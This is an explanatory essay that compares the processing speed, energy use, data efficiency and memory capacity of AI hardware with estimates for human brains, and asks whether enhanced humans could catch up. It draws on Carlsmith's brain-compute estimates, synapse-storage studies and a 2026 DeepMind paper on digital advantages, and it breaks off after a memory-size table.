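# Computing resources of AI systems and enhanced human minds: could people ever catch up?

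## What is being compared

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program that runs on computers, and its owners can expand it by adding chips and storage or by running more copies at once. A human brain is limited in size by the skull and in energy by the body, and after childhood it changes mostly through learning. Some people take stimulants to improve it, a few have electrodes in the cortex, and others hope for genetic selection or a quantum computer connected to the brain. The question is whether AI's greater access to storage and processing would keep it ahead of people who enhanced their minds, even with quantum computers.

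A processor is the chip that does the arithmetic. Engineers usually measure its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a basic step such as an addition. Compute is the amount of calculation a system can do, either as a total or as a rate. Memory holds the data that the processor works on, and memory bandwidth is how much of that data the processor can read or write each second. A fast chip with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Training builds an AI model from data by setting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The weights are stored in a file. Loading that file onto suitable hardware and running the model creates one instance of it, and doing this on a thousand machines creates a thousand instances with the same knowledge.

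There are five main routes on the human side. Genetic enhancement means selecting or editing embryos for variants linked to higher intelligence, so it helps only the next generation. Drugs alter the brain's chemistry for some hours, usually to sharpen attention or hold off fatigue. An implant, or brain–computer interface, reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. A quantum co-processor would be an attached computer that does certain calculations for its user with qubits, units that can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. Whole-brain emulation, also called uploading, is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. The first four routes keep the living brain at work, and a person whose thinking they improve is an enhanced human mind. Emulation is a different case because it replaces the living brain.

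### The argument for a digital advantage

The case for a built-in digital advantage predates the current generation of AI. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the reasons into four groups, beginning with hardware. He argued that a digital mind can run on a better machine than the minimum needed to roughly match a human brain's processing power and memory, while a person cannot drastically upgrade their brain. Even a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year. The benefit of extra processors is less straightforward, since some work has to happen in order, but Sotala thought they could still let a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

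His second group concerns self-improvement. A digital mind with access to its own code could test changes on copies of itself and keep the ones that work. It could also adopt better algorithms, which can matter more than better machines. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. Effective compute, a measure used throughout this subject, adjusts raw compute for such algorithmic gains. The next group concerns co-operation. A person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, while a digital mind needs only an available computer to copy itself onto, and copies with identical goals have no reason to cheat one another. The last group covers human handicaps, such as the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard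 one.

Sotala was cautious about how much of this would come true. The hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, and nearly all the others assume that minds are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, even a mind working on itself could be slow to improve. Sotala applied most of his list to uploads as well as AI. The advantages come from being digital, so a mind that began as a human one could have them too.

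Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes in full. He gave figures for the five that concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than a hundred or so steps in sequence. A microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while computers can send theirs at the speed of light. Signal speed limits how large a mind can be if its parts must communicate quickly. If any part must be able to reach any other and get a reply within 10 milliseconds, a nerve signal can cover only 60 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds each way, so a biological brain could fill at most about 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom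 put the electronic limit at roughly the volume of a dwarf planet.

The rest of Bostrom's hardware list covers the number of computing elements, storage (human working memory holds four or five items at a time) and reliability, including freedom from fatigue. On the software side, programmers can edit and copy a digital mind, and it can have specialized modules for engineering or programming, as people have for vision. Its copies can share goals and swap memories, although swapping memories requires a common format, which he thought the first emulations would lack. He granted that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers in 2014, but he based his argument on the much higher upper limits for machines.

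The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called its underlying claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and found the support for it reasonably powerful but incomplete. Anyone who wants to conclude from a list of advantages that machines will take off on their own, or that people are doomed, has to show that the advantages are of the right kind for that conclusion. Danaher also doubted that perfect co-operation among copies would be as easy as it sounds, since some self-interest may be useful to any intelligent machine.

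The most recent version of the argument is in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from the fact that an AI's code describes it completely. Any sufficiently powerful computer can run that code, and anyone with access can copy it exactly, along with everything the system remembers. The paper derives six advantages from this, which the table below sets beside the nearest items in the 2012 and 2014 lists.

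| Advantage (2026) | What it consists of | Nearest item in 2012 | Nearest item in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | An AI takes in several books in seconds and could act through equally fast sensors and machinery | Superior communication | Added sensors |
| Internal processing speed | More compute speeds up a line of reasoning or runs more of them at once | Serial and parallel power | Speed, number and connection of computing elements |
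| Working memory and memorisation | An AI keeps far more material at hand, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet | Increased memory | Storage capacity |
| Substrate independence | An AI moves to a better computer, possibly while it is running | Hardware upgrades | Scalable hardware |
| Lossless replication | Operators copy, pause, back up and restart an AI, memories included | Copyability | Duplicability |
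| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances pass on what they have learned, in some cases as the raw learning signal | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing |

Genewein and colleagues left out some of the older items, among them shared goals and freedom from human bias, and kept only properties that grow with more compute or better hardware. This selection supports their main claim, because if every advantage on their list grows with compute, more compute widens the gap between AI and people. They accept that people also gain from faster computers, for instance by collecting and processing more data, but they write that AIs "will benefit disproportionately".

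A person who buys a computer ten times as fast still reads the results at the old speed and forgets most of them by the following week, whereas an AI running on the same computer can think faster. This argument rests on how the two kinds of mind are built, and it assumes that nobody can scale a biological mind in these six ways. Every route to enhancement is an attempt to overcome that limit, at least in part.

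Genewein and colleagues also name some disadvantages of digital minds. Analogue computation, the kind that brains do, could in principle use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals between analogue and digital whenever it interacts with the physical world. They also report Neil Lawrence's argument that the human limitation in the first row of the table has a benefit. People can say and hear far less per second than their brains process, so they have to build deep models of the world and of each other in order to communicate. A machine that can exchange information much faster doesn't need such abstractions to communicate and may never form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some of them, but whether it passes on enough is an open question.

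### Three readings of "always ahead"

The claim that AI will always be ahead can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may be that, on a given date, an AI has more compute, memory or bandwidth available to it than any enhanced human does. The resource gap is the ratio between the two amounts. Engineers can estimate this gap, at least roughly, and the lists above are most directly relevant to it.

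The claim may instead be about ability, meaning that AI does better than any enhanced human at every task. The capability gap, which is the difference in what the two can accomplish, need not grow in step with the resource gap. For example, a bright child and a supercomputer will draw every game of noughts and crosses. A single task at which people still do better is enough to refute this version of the claim.

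By that standard AI is not ahead at the end of 2026, though at some tasks it has gone far beyond what people had managed. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. By May one model working alone had completed some tasks that take skilled people about 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to records from inside OpenAI and Google in which models manage much shorter pieces of messy everyday work. Models also still make mistakes on questions that people find simple. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*,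 asked 18 models such questions, including how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the test required a right answer every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

The third reading is that AI stays ahead forever, whatever people become. Measurements from 2026 cannot settle this, because it covers people who do not exist yet and enhancements that nobody has built, so it needs an argument about limits. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". If he is right, people could catch up only by giving up their living brains. They would then have the same kind of hardware as the AI, and it would be unclear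 in what sense a human had caught up with a machine.

### The moving target

It is also hard to say what AI is supposed to be ahead of, because people can do more as their tools, schools and textbooks improve. Genewein and colleagues take this to its extreme. Given any task, people could first build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, or large groups of experts, at nearly all cognitive tasks) and then use it to do the task. No machine could then ever beat humanity, because whatever the machine did would count as a human achievement. They call this clearly against the spirit of the term "superintelligence".

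They address this by fixing the human side of the comparison. As a minimum, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The early date matters because a group with 2010 technology could not first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. They also consider defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", which means that a system performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. They set this definition aside partly because it may be much harder to meet, since people might keep contributing something until AI is very advanced. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would no longer matter, when someone would still have to get the system to produce things that people find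 worthwhile.

Fixing the human side at 2010 works well for defining superintelligence, but it doesn't suit a question about enhancement because it excludes the improvements at issue. A better approach is to let people change and ask, for each task, where the thinking happens. A device counts as part of the human side as long as the result still depends on the living brain's work. A notebook passes this test, as do an implant that speeds up typing and a quantum co-processor that returns one number in the middle of a chemist's reasoning. If the result would be just as good without the person, the achievement belongs to the AI, and the person is its owner or customer. The obsolescence idea is too strict as a definition of superintelligence, but it is useful here as a test of single tasks.

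A person working with an AI should be compared with the same AI working alone. Comparing the pair with an unaided human, or with last year's model, reveals little about whether the person still contributes. An emulation of a human brain does not count as an enhanced human mind here, because it has no living brain, but it did not start out as an AI either, so it needs a separate comparison.

The line between AI systems and enhanced human minds will not always be sharp. Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, probably more than people had ever written of that kind of code, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. No person typed out the proof, but a mathematician chose the problem and steered the work. Someone would have to run it again without him to find out whether Claude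 would still have succeeded.

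## Processing speed and total computation

Processing is the easiest part of the resource gap to measure, at least for machines. It has two dimensions, serial speed (how quickly one step can follow another) and parallel capacity (how many steps can happen at once). A hall full of slow clerks will sort a million letters sooner than one fast clerk, because together they have more parallel capacity. But the fast clerk will sooner finish a long sum in which each line depends on the result of the line above.

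### A slow brain with many parts

By Bostrom's figures, a processor starts ten million steps in the 5 milliseconds a neuron needs between firings. The difference in signal speed is smaller. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly 1.7 million times as fast as the fastest nerve signal, and electrical signals in copper cable move at a similar speed. The fastest nerve signal would take 1.25 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, and in that time light could travel 250 kilometres along a fibre. Network switches add delays, but in principle a signal could cross a large data centre in less time than a nerve signal takes to cross the brain.

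The brain makes up for the slowness of its neurons by having close to 100 billion of them, each connected to thousands of others and all working at the same time. Recognising a face takes a fraction of a second, which is long enough for perhaps a few dozen steps in a row, but each step can involve millions of cells. This is why for decades no computer could match a toddler at telling cats from dogs. However, many of the most useful algorithms are hard to split into parallel parts, as Bostrom pointed out in the passage that AI Impacts reproduces. The brain is slow at these, which is why a pocket calculator beats a mathematician at long multiplication.

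A processor core does a handful of simple operations on a few numbers in each cycle, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of connections each time it fires. A present-day AI model also needs billions of operations to produce a single word. A machine whose processor cycles ten million times faster than a neuron fires therefore does not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person.

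Adding processors does not fully solve the problem either. Sotala gives the rule, which Gene Amdahl published in 1967. If a share *f* of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in order, then *n* processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a job is parallel, 1,000 processors speed it up by a factor of 19.6, and no number of processors can speed it up by more than 20, because the remaining 5% must run serially. John Gustafson added in 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and that usually the parallel part grows. This fits Sotala's hope that extra processors would let a mind follow more trains of thought at once. In support, he cites studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species. These correlations have other possible explanations,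 but they fit the idea that a larger parallel machine is more able even when its parts are no faster.

### How fast models write

A language model's writing speed is a better guide to its pace than a clock rate. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which NVIDIA's newest system ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, at 3,400 output tokens a second, or about 150,000 words a minute. An adult reads silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speaks at about 150 and types at perhaps 40, so the model wrote over 600 times as fast as a person reads, 1,000 times as fast as one speaks and almost 4,000 times as fast as one types. The model's input in the test was 100,000 tokens long,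 which would take the same adult about five hours to read.

These ratios are large, but thousands of times smaller than the ratio of clock rates. A rough calculation shows why. A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so Gemma needs about 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s to produce 3,400 tokens a second, leaving aside the extra work for long texts. (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by 14 zeros.) NVIDIA lists the peak rate of the rack, which holds 72 of its Rubin chips, as 1.26×10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, about 6,000 times as much. The quoted speed is therefore presumably that of a single reply. The rack can use its spare capacity to write other replies at the same time, but that capacity can do little to speed up this one, because each token depends on the tokens before it and the weights must be moved repeatedly from memory to the processors.

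Gemma 4 31B is also a fairly small model, and larger ones generally write more slowly on the same equipment. A model writing only 100 tokens a second would still produce 4,500 words a minute, nearly 20 times human reading speed. It might not reach an answer sooner than a person, though, because many models write out their reasoning before they reply. A problem that takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning would need 3 seconds at the higher speed and 100 seconds at the lower one, and an expert who has seen a similar problem before may recognise the answer in less time than that. The model's advantage is much more secure on long tasks, since nobody can draft a 300-page document in a few minutes.

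### Estimating the brain's compute

Comparing total processing is harder, because researchers have to estimate the brain's FLOP/s. The most thorough attempt is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who then worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

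The method Carlsmith trusted most counts the signals that pass between neurons. He starts with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions across which one neuron affects another. He reads the evidence as showing that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below the 200 it can reach. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. A simple model of one signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the truth is more complicated, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires. The upper end is enough for more biological detail than he expects many computational neuroscientists to think necessary.

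This estimate also assumes that learning, meaning the slow changes in synapses and neurons, fits within the same budget, and that the brain's other signalling, such as slower chemical messages and the activity of non-neuronal cells, adds little to the total. Carlsmith thinks both assumptions are more likely true than not, partly because these processes tend to be slower or less precise than ordinary firing. He acknowledges that neuroscientists still can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal. Extrapolating from one very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could raise the figure for the whole brain to about 10²¹. Noise and redundancy among neurons could lower it to below 10¹³ if neurons don't need to be modelled individually.

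Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scales up. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it only detects edges and motion. It does more than that, and neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain, and scaling up the neural networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith tried the same with the visual cortex, using an image classifier that needs 10⁹ FLOP per picture and some inputs he calls "very made-up", and got a range of 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

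The brain's energy supply may limit how much computation it can do. Under Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that supply could do at most about 7×10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This would be a firm upper limit if brains worked by ordinary FLOPs, but they need not, and in theory a computer can do very complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks the computation needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed this figure, since several of the experts were confident that the brain's processing is far from the limit.

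The last method estimates the brain's computation from how much information it moves around. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* counts each signal through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, the unit used in a standard supercomputer test. It puts the brain at 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ steps a second, about one to thirty times the rate of the record-holding supercomputer of the time. Top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step per second, so a brain with the same ratio would have 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But the researcher Paul Christiano judged that a single V100, an NVIDIA graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could move information about as well as a brain, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith had not checked either argument and gave them little weight.

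Overall, Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He compares his task to studying a steel bridge to find out how many bricks would do the same job. He might find that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a cleverer builder might use far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "is". In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the full report behind the summary, Carlsmith (2020) also warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who lean towards low numbers.

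Other estimates vary just as widely. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, reports the futurist Ray Kurzweil's estimates that doing what the brain does takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second and simulating its parts takes 10¹⁹. For simulating a particular person's brain, Sotala quotes a range of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. Simulation takes more computation because it has to reproduce the brain's own methods, whereas an AI's designers can use any method that works.

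Later critics have disputed how useful such figures are. Some argue for lower figures on the grounds that a language model from 2022 already held much of what perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores. Others reply that this assumes the conclusion, because the hardest part of the question is how much capacity human-level language requires. Another objection is that a running brain shouldn't be compared with the training of an AI model. Training is closer to everything a person learns while growing up, so the right figure would be the brain's rate multiplied by about a billion seconds, or 31 years. With Carlsmith's middle estimate, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. Some artificial systems have a similar gap between learning and doing, such as an image classifier Carlsmith mentions, whose training took a billion times as much computation as classifying one picture.

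### Dividing chips by brains

The table divides the computing rates of AI hardware by Carlsmith's low, middle and high estimates for the brain. NVIDIA lists one Rubin chip at 1.75×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, again at 8-bit precision. The best figures for large sites come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data centre by compute, equivalent to 1,475,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts each H100 as 1.979×10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site's total is 2.9×10²¹ operations a second. The last row of the table covers the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that the industry had sold worldwide through 2025, according to Epoch AI.

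| Hardware | Peak FLOP/s (8-bit) | Brains at 10¹³ | Brains at 10¹⁵ | Brains at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin chip | 1.75×10¹⁶ | 1,750 | 17.5 | 0.175 |
| Rack of 72 Rubin chips | 1.26×10¹⁸ | 126,000 | 1,260 | 12.6 |
| Colossus 2 | 2.9×10²¹ | 290 million | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 4.0×10²² | 4 billion | 40 million | 400,000 |

Even on the high estimate, six Rubin chips can do as much arithmetic as one brain needs. Carlsmith thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed 10²¹ FLOP/s, and even at that level Colossus 2 could match almost three brains. At peak speed, it could do 10²⁴ operations, the middle estimate for 31 years of one person's brain activity, in under six minutes. If AI systems still lack some human abilities at the end of 2026, the reason is unlikely to be that they can do less arithmetic than one person's brain.

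An enhancement that doubled a brain's processing would halve every number in the table. On the middle estimate, Colossus 2 would still have the computing power of well over a million such brains. A person can also rent chips and get the same FLOP/s as any other customer, but that computation happens outside the brain.

As the bottom row shows, all the AI chips sold through 2025 had about 0.5% of the processing of the world's 8 billion human brains on the middle estimate. Even on the low estimate, they had only about half. People may well have had the larger total, even though the record for the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The machines' advantage is that their owners can apply a million brains' worth of arithmetic to one problem, while people have to divide the work between separate brains and then talk to each other.

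These quotients assume plenty of memory, fast access to it, and software that may not have been written yet, so a Rubin chip can't necessarily do the work of 17 minds today, or even of one. But since 10¹⁵ is an estimate of what would be enough, better software could get more than 17 minds' worth of work out of the same chip.

The hardware figures are theoretical peaks, which real programs rarely reach. Several companies share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI points out that the largest data centre is not necessarily the largest training cluster. The choice of precision matters even more. A Rubin chip does 4×10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers but only 3.3×10¹³ with the 64-bit numbers used in many scientific simulations, which is a thirtieth of a brain on the middle estimate. Low precision is probably the fairer choice, since neurons are noisy and AI developers have found that 8 bits are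 enough for most training, but the factor of 500 between 8-bit and 64-bit speeds makes the FLOP a loose unit. The uncertainty about the brain is much larger. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth four times out of five, while Carlsmith's main range spans a factor of 10,000.

### Energy

The brain is known for extreme energy efficiency, and its total consumption is indeed low, at about 20 watts, less than many laptops. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put a single Rubin chip at roughly 1,800 watts, based on pre-launch guidance. Colossus 2's computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, as much as 62 million brains.

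Whether brains or AI chips use less energy per operation depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is used. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips with a combined peak of 7×10²⁰ FLOP/s. That works out to 0.14 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including the energy used by supporting equipment.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brain's energy per operation | Power for the same rate on Rubin chips |
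|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 picojoules | 1.4 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.02 picojoules | 140 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.0002 picojoules | 14,000 watts |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about seven times as efficient as the chips. On the high estimate it is 700 times as efficient, and on the low one it is a fourteenth as efficient. The two are equally efficient if the brain needs about 1.4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is well inside Carlsmith's range. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because it includes the power used by the data centre's support systems but only the brain's own power. A resting adult body uses about 100 watts, and if this is counted because the body feeds and cools the brain, the brain's advantage on the middle estimate almost disappears. Real programs fall short of the chips' peak rate, which shifts the comparison back towards the brain.

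The brain's energy efficiency is a limited advantage for people because electricity is cheap compared with wages. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run Rubin chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs less than 2 cents an hour, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it costs about $1.40. Both are far below an hour's wages in a rich country, although the chips themselves are expensive. The brain's efficiency matters more where power is scarce, such as in a small robot that has to carry its own battery.

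### Learning from little

People have a clearer advantage in how little data they need. NVIDIA bases one of its training projections on a model that learns from 100 trillion tokens, or about 75 trillion words. Someone who read 240 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 20 would get through 1.7 billion words, less than one part in 40,000 of that amount. People learn to speak, argue and do a job on a small fraction of what that reader would get through. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that taught itself the board game Go, played about 5 million games in training, while a person who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000.

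Comparing people and large language models by the number of words they learn from somewhat understates how well the models learn. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own experiments, and evolution gave them a brain already prepared for learning. A large language model also learns dozens of languages and has some knowledge of almost every field, which no person ever has. But people can often learn a new game or office routine from a few examples, and neither objection makes that less impressive.

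AI developers can partly make up for a shortage of good data with computation. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may get around the shortage fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate themselves, by acting in simulations or in the real world. AlphaGo Zero did this in Go, where the rules determine who has won. This is much harder in medicine, where a doctor may see three patients with a rare disease in her career and has to learn what she can from them. A simulation could supply a million more cases, but only if someone already understood the disease well enough to write the simulation.

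## Storage, access to memory and copying

Someone who learns from a few examples still has to store what they learned and retrieve it later. Computers seem to have an advantage here, but its size depends on what one counts. The brain's physical storage capacity is probably larger than the weight file of any openly available AI model, but what people can show they remember would fit on an old memory stick.

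### What a brain could hold

Engineers measure storage in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, and eight bits make a byte. Neuroscientists think that brains store long-term memories largely by changing the strength of synapses, so estimating a brain's capacity requires knowing how many synapses it has and how many different strengths each can have.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many distinguishable strengths a synapse can have. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories, measuring 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre. They then looked for places where the output fibre of one neuron touched the same branch of another neuron twice. Two such synapses have had the same history of signals,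 so they should be the same size if the brain sets strengths precisely. Their sizes were nearly the same, with a typical variation of 8.3% within a pair. The largest synapses were about 60 times the size of the smallest. Given the variation within pairs, that range can hold 26 sizes that an ideal observer could tell apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits.

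That figure is based on 17 pairs of synapses, but it doesn't depend much on the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, analysed the same block of tissue in a different way and found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes and 4.1 to 4.59 bits per synapse. Neither analysis shows whether synapses elsewhere in the brain, or in people, are equally precise.

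The number of synapses is much less certain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published counts, which run from 30 billion to 138 billion neurons per brain and from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. With 86 billion neurons, the result of one of the more robust counting methods, and 1,000 synapses each, the calculation is

86 × 10⁹ neurons × 1,000 synapses × 4.7 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ bits,

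or about 51 terabytes (a terabyte, TB, is a trillion bytes). With 10,000 synapses per neuron it comes to 505 TB, and with 30,000 to about 1,500 TB. Nowinski halves the number of synapses, because each one joins two neurons and might otherwise count twice. That would halve these totals too.

These estimates are all upper limits, because they assume that every synapse varies independently and that the brain uses every synapse for memory. But about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most language and reasoning, has perhaps 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, enough to store 88 TB. However, the pattern of connections may hold information too, not only their strengths. Nowinski uses 14 bytes to record which neurons a synapse joins and at which points, about 24 times as much as for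 its strength. Nobody knows how much of that pattern comes from learning.

The brain also writes to this store slowly. Synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so a strength this precise must reflect an average over many signals. Bartol and colleagues calculate that the averaging takes at least 2 to 22 minutes for a neuron that fires once a second, depending on how reliable the synapse is.

### What people remember

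Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much information people remember from their behaviour rather than from the brain's hardware. He used measured rates at which people take in and lose information, and the amount of information people need for the things they do from memory. His estimates were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Lecture notes sometimes credit him with 10¹² to 10¹⁵ bits, which is a thousand to a million times his actual figure.

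*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments behind Landauer's estimate of human memory. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material removed the effect of intelligent guessing. When Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying, he got about two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 70 years would give 2.9 × 10⁹ bits before any forgetting.

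People can recognise a face after twenty years even if they learn only about two bits a second, because recognition needs little information. In an experiment that Standing describes, people looked once at 2,560 photographs for 5 or 10 seconds each. Shown pairs of photographs afterwards, they picked the one they had seen about 90% of the time. Landauer estimated that each remembered item takes 10 to 14 bits. Even at 14 bits each, all 2,560 photographs would take 4.5 kilobytes, less than the file size of one small photograph, and the learning rate would be between 1 and 3 bits a second.

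The same example shows why Landauer's figure may be too low. A test measures only the information needed to answer it, and a person who remembers a photograph of a harbour may know much more about it than whether they have seen it before. Merkle points out that the estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be 4,000 times smaller than the lowest of the three synaptic totals.

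Later work on language also produced a small estimate. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an adult English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits about the language. About 12 million are for the meanings of words, assuming 40,000 words and idioms, each described by 300 dimensions at one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words take 400,000 bits and grammar takes about 700. Their full range is 0.8 million to 41 million bits. Even a total ten times larger than their main estimate would not approach what the synapses could hold.

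Landauer speculated that people can recall facts so flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than their memories require. If he was right, the brain isn't short of storage, and an enhancement that simply added more would be unnecessary.

### Getting at a memory

People are limited mostly by their access to memory. Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, has room for four or five items, and practice can make each item larger. An experienced chess player sees a castled king, its rook and three pawns as one item, while a beginner sees five pieces. But this only helps in fields the person has practiced, and a chess master is no better than anyone else at keeping an unfamiliar phone number in mind.

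People have to retrieve everything else from long-term memory, usually with a cue such as a name or a smell. This can bring up a useful connection that nobody would have thought to search for, but it often fails. In research reported by Willingham (2015), the average loss of school learning was about 28% when people had to recall a fact and 16% (across 52 experiments) when they only had to recognise the right answer. These averages cover very different lengths of time, but the difference suggests that some of the missing knowledge was still in the brain and could be retrieved with a prompt.

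A notebook or phone can prompt a person's memory, and anyone can buy more storage than they could ever use. One terabyte of plain text holds roughly 170 billion words, which would take about 1,300 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleep. An enhanced human could therefore match an AI's storage by buying the same drives, but could use very little of it.

### The layers of machine memory

An AI system has several kinds of memory, which differ greatly in size and speed. The weights hold what a model learned in training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot called the world's largest open-weight model when it launched in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. At one byte per weight, they take up 2.8 TB.

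| Store | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 megabytes |
| An adult's memory (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Kimi K3's weights at 8 bits each | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 2.8 TB |
| Synapses, 1,000 per neuron | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 51 TB |
| Synapses, 30,000 per neuron | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 TB |

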